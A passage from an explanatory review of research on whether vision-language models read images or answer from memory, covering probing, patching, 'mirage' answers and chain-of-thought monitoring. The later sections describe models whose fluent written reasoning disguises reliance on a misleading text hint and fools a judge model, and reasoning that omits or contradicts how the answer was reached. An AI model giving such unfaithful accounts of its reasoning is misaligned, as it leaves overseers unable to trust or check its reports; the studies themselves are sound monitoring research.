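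Probes could identify the colour with an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each model, and above 0.99 by the middle. Their confidence was about the same on pictures where the model went on to answer "yellow". The encoder had therefore passed the colour on in the failures too, which makes blindness an unlikely explanation. It is less clear that the models then overruled the colour. A probe can find blue in vectors that the model's later steps never use, so the probes can't separate the second kind of failure from the third.

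Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used patching to look for the cause. They replaced every vector at one layer of the blue-banana run with the vectors from a run on a yellow banana, and 60 to 84% of the answers changed to "yellow". This result is almost guaranteed at any layer. Everything the model computes afterward depends on the replaced vectors, so its answer has to begin as it would for a yellow banana.

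In most models, patching only the image positions had nearly the same effect as patching all positions. Patching only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers. So at that depth the colour was still in the image positions. No patch turned a "yellow" answer into a "blue" one, as expected, because the copied vectors came from pictures of yellow bananas. These patches show where the colour is represented when the model answers correctly, but they don't explain its wrong answers.

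Across seven models, the gap between the scores for "blue" and "yellow" at the last layer correlated with success at 0.847. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count a success when "blue" has the higher score at that layer, so the correlation follows partly from their definition. By that count, InternVL2 followed the picture 58% of the time. In a later experiment on a random 293 of the same pictures, its starting rate was 83.6%. A random subset could hardly differ that much, so the two figures must measure different things, and some of the "failures" may not be wrong answers.

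Overruling still fits some behaviour on charts. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, answered from memory until the prompt told it to trust the chart. But a banana's colour fills much of the picture, while a bar's height depends on a few rows of pixels. Models are therefore probably more prone to the first two kinds of failure on charts than on bananas.

### Two ways of answering without an image

*Mirage Probes*, by Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, proposes that models answer questions without an image in two ways. In the first, which Asadi and colleagues had already suggested, the model forms a false image internally. In the second, it answers from patterns in the text alone. Rewriting the questions might fix the second but not the first.

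The researchers studied Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B on radiology, clinical and college-exam questions, with no set devoted to charts. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. To keep the wording from giving the label away, they paired slightly rephrased versions of the same question that had received different labels.

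Linear probes on the models' main internal vectors distinguished the two labels with 57 to 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 45 to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, but by only 1 to 13 points, on test sets of at most 100 examples. A probe given the difference between the vectors with and without the image reached 71 to 97%, but it had an advantage because the labels come from comparing the same two runs.

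The label is also imprecise. A model could use an X-ray to reach the same answer it would have guessed without the image, and the reply would still count as mirage-like.

The case for two mechanisms rests on differences between the question sets. Probes worked best on radiology, where 98% of the mirage-like replies were to questions that GPT-5-mini judged impossible without the image, compared with 58% for the college set and 50% for the clinical set. But nearly all the radiology questions need the image, including those with non-mirage-like replies, so the 98% share reflects the choice of questions more than the mechanism.

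A better piece of evidence is a measure of how much the question's text helps:

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?").

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on the college questions, meaning the text made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On radiology it was −0.41, so the text didn't help. On average, then, a model that answers a radiology question confidently without the X-ray isn't getting the answer from the wording, but this doesn't show that the model has formed an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and say that testing it would require interventions such as patching.

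### A fluent description is not a reading

All of these tools need access to a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can use them only on open models. The models in the studies above have between 1 and 72 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier. Dong and Crisan also gave their questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but could only score the answers. For the strongest closed models, the nearest substitute is often the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

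A model might write, "The 2023 bar ends just under the gridline at 50, so sales were about 48." It could have written this by reading the chart, or by remembering the number and working backwards to a description of the bar.

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a reader could tell from a model's written reasoning if its answer came from the picture or the text. They used maths problems that appeared entirely inside a picture, and added a misleading hint as text, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." The models followed most kinds of hint more often than chance would explain, on problems they usually got right without one. A second model read the reasoning and judged which source the answer had come from.

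The judge did better with the older Qwen2.5-VL models, whose short reasoning often contradicted the picture. It struggled with the Qwen3-VL models that their developers had trained to reason at length. These models mentioned the hint more often, but they worked it into a coherent argument that a judge unaware of the hint tended to mistake for genuine visual reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini was no better as a judge in a smaller check. The experiment shows that more fluent reasoning can be harder to check, but it covered four models and one set of maths diagrams, so it doesn't measure how often this happens with charts.

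Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also cut the reasoning of 18 models short at each step and measured which answer was ahead. The final answer was often already ahead before the reasoning began or within its first few steps, and the remaining steps reinforced it. However, the models trained for reasoning did get more of the maths problems right as they wrote more.

In a related test that included charts, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026, *Seeing Is Not Checking*) began the model's reasoning on 1,000 ChartQA questions with a false sentence about a value on the chart. This is like opening with "Brackwell's 2023 sales were 58" when the label above the bar is 48. The model could still check the image. Ten open models were tested on questions they had answered correctly without the false sentence. With it, they gave the right answer 69% of the time and the answer it implied 20% of the time. With a harmless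 opening sentence, they were right 96% of the time.

Accuracy ranged from 98.5% for Gemma-4-26B to 38.7% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Replacing the chart with its data table raised average accuracy from 69% to 79%, though two models did worse with the table. Because the false sentence changed a value printed on the chart, a model could have caught it by reading the label and ignoring the bar.

The false sentence lowered accuracy more when it began "Looking at the image". Across charts, photographs and maths problems together, this opening cut InternVL3.5-8B's share of correct answers from 61% to 44%. The claim of having looked at the image evidently made the model less likely to check it.

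Attention measurements also didn't settle whether the models used the image. When models adopted the false sentence, they gave the image at least 74% as much attention as when they rejected it, wherever this was measured. On photographs, their attention was still concentrated on the object in question.

Written reasoning can also mislead by suggesting that a model never checked the chart when it did. In a sample of 3,000 pieces of reasoning, more than half of those in which the model recovered from the false sentence contained no mention that anything was wrong. Some models settled on the false answer in their reasoning and then gave the right one.
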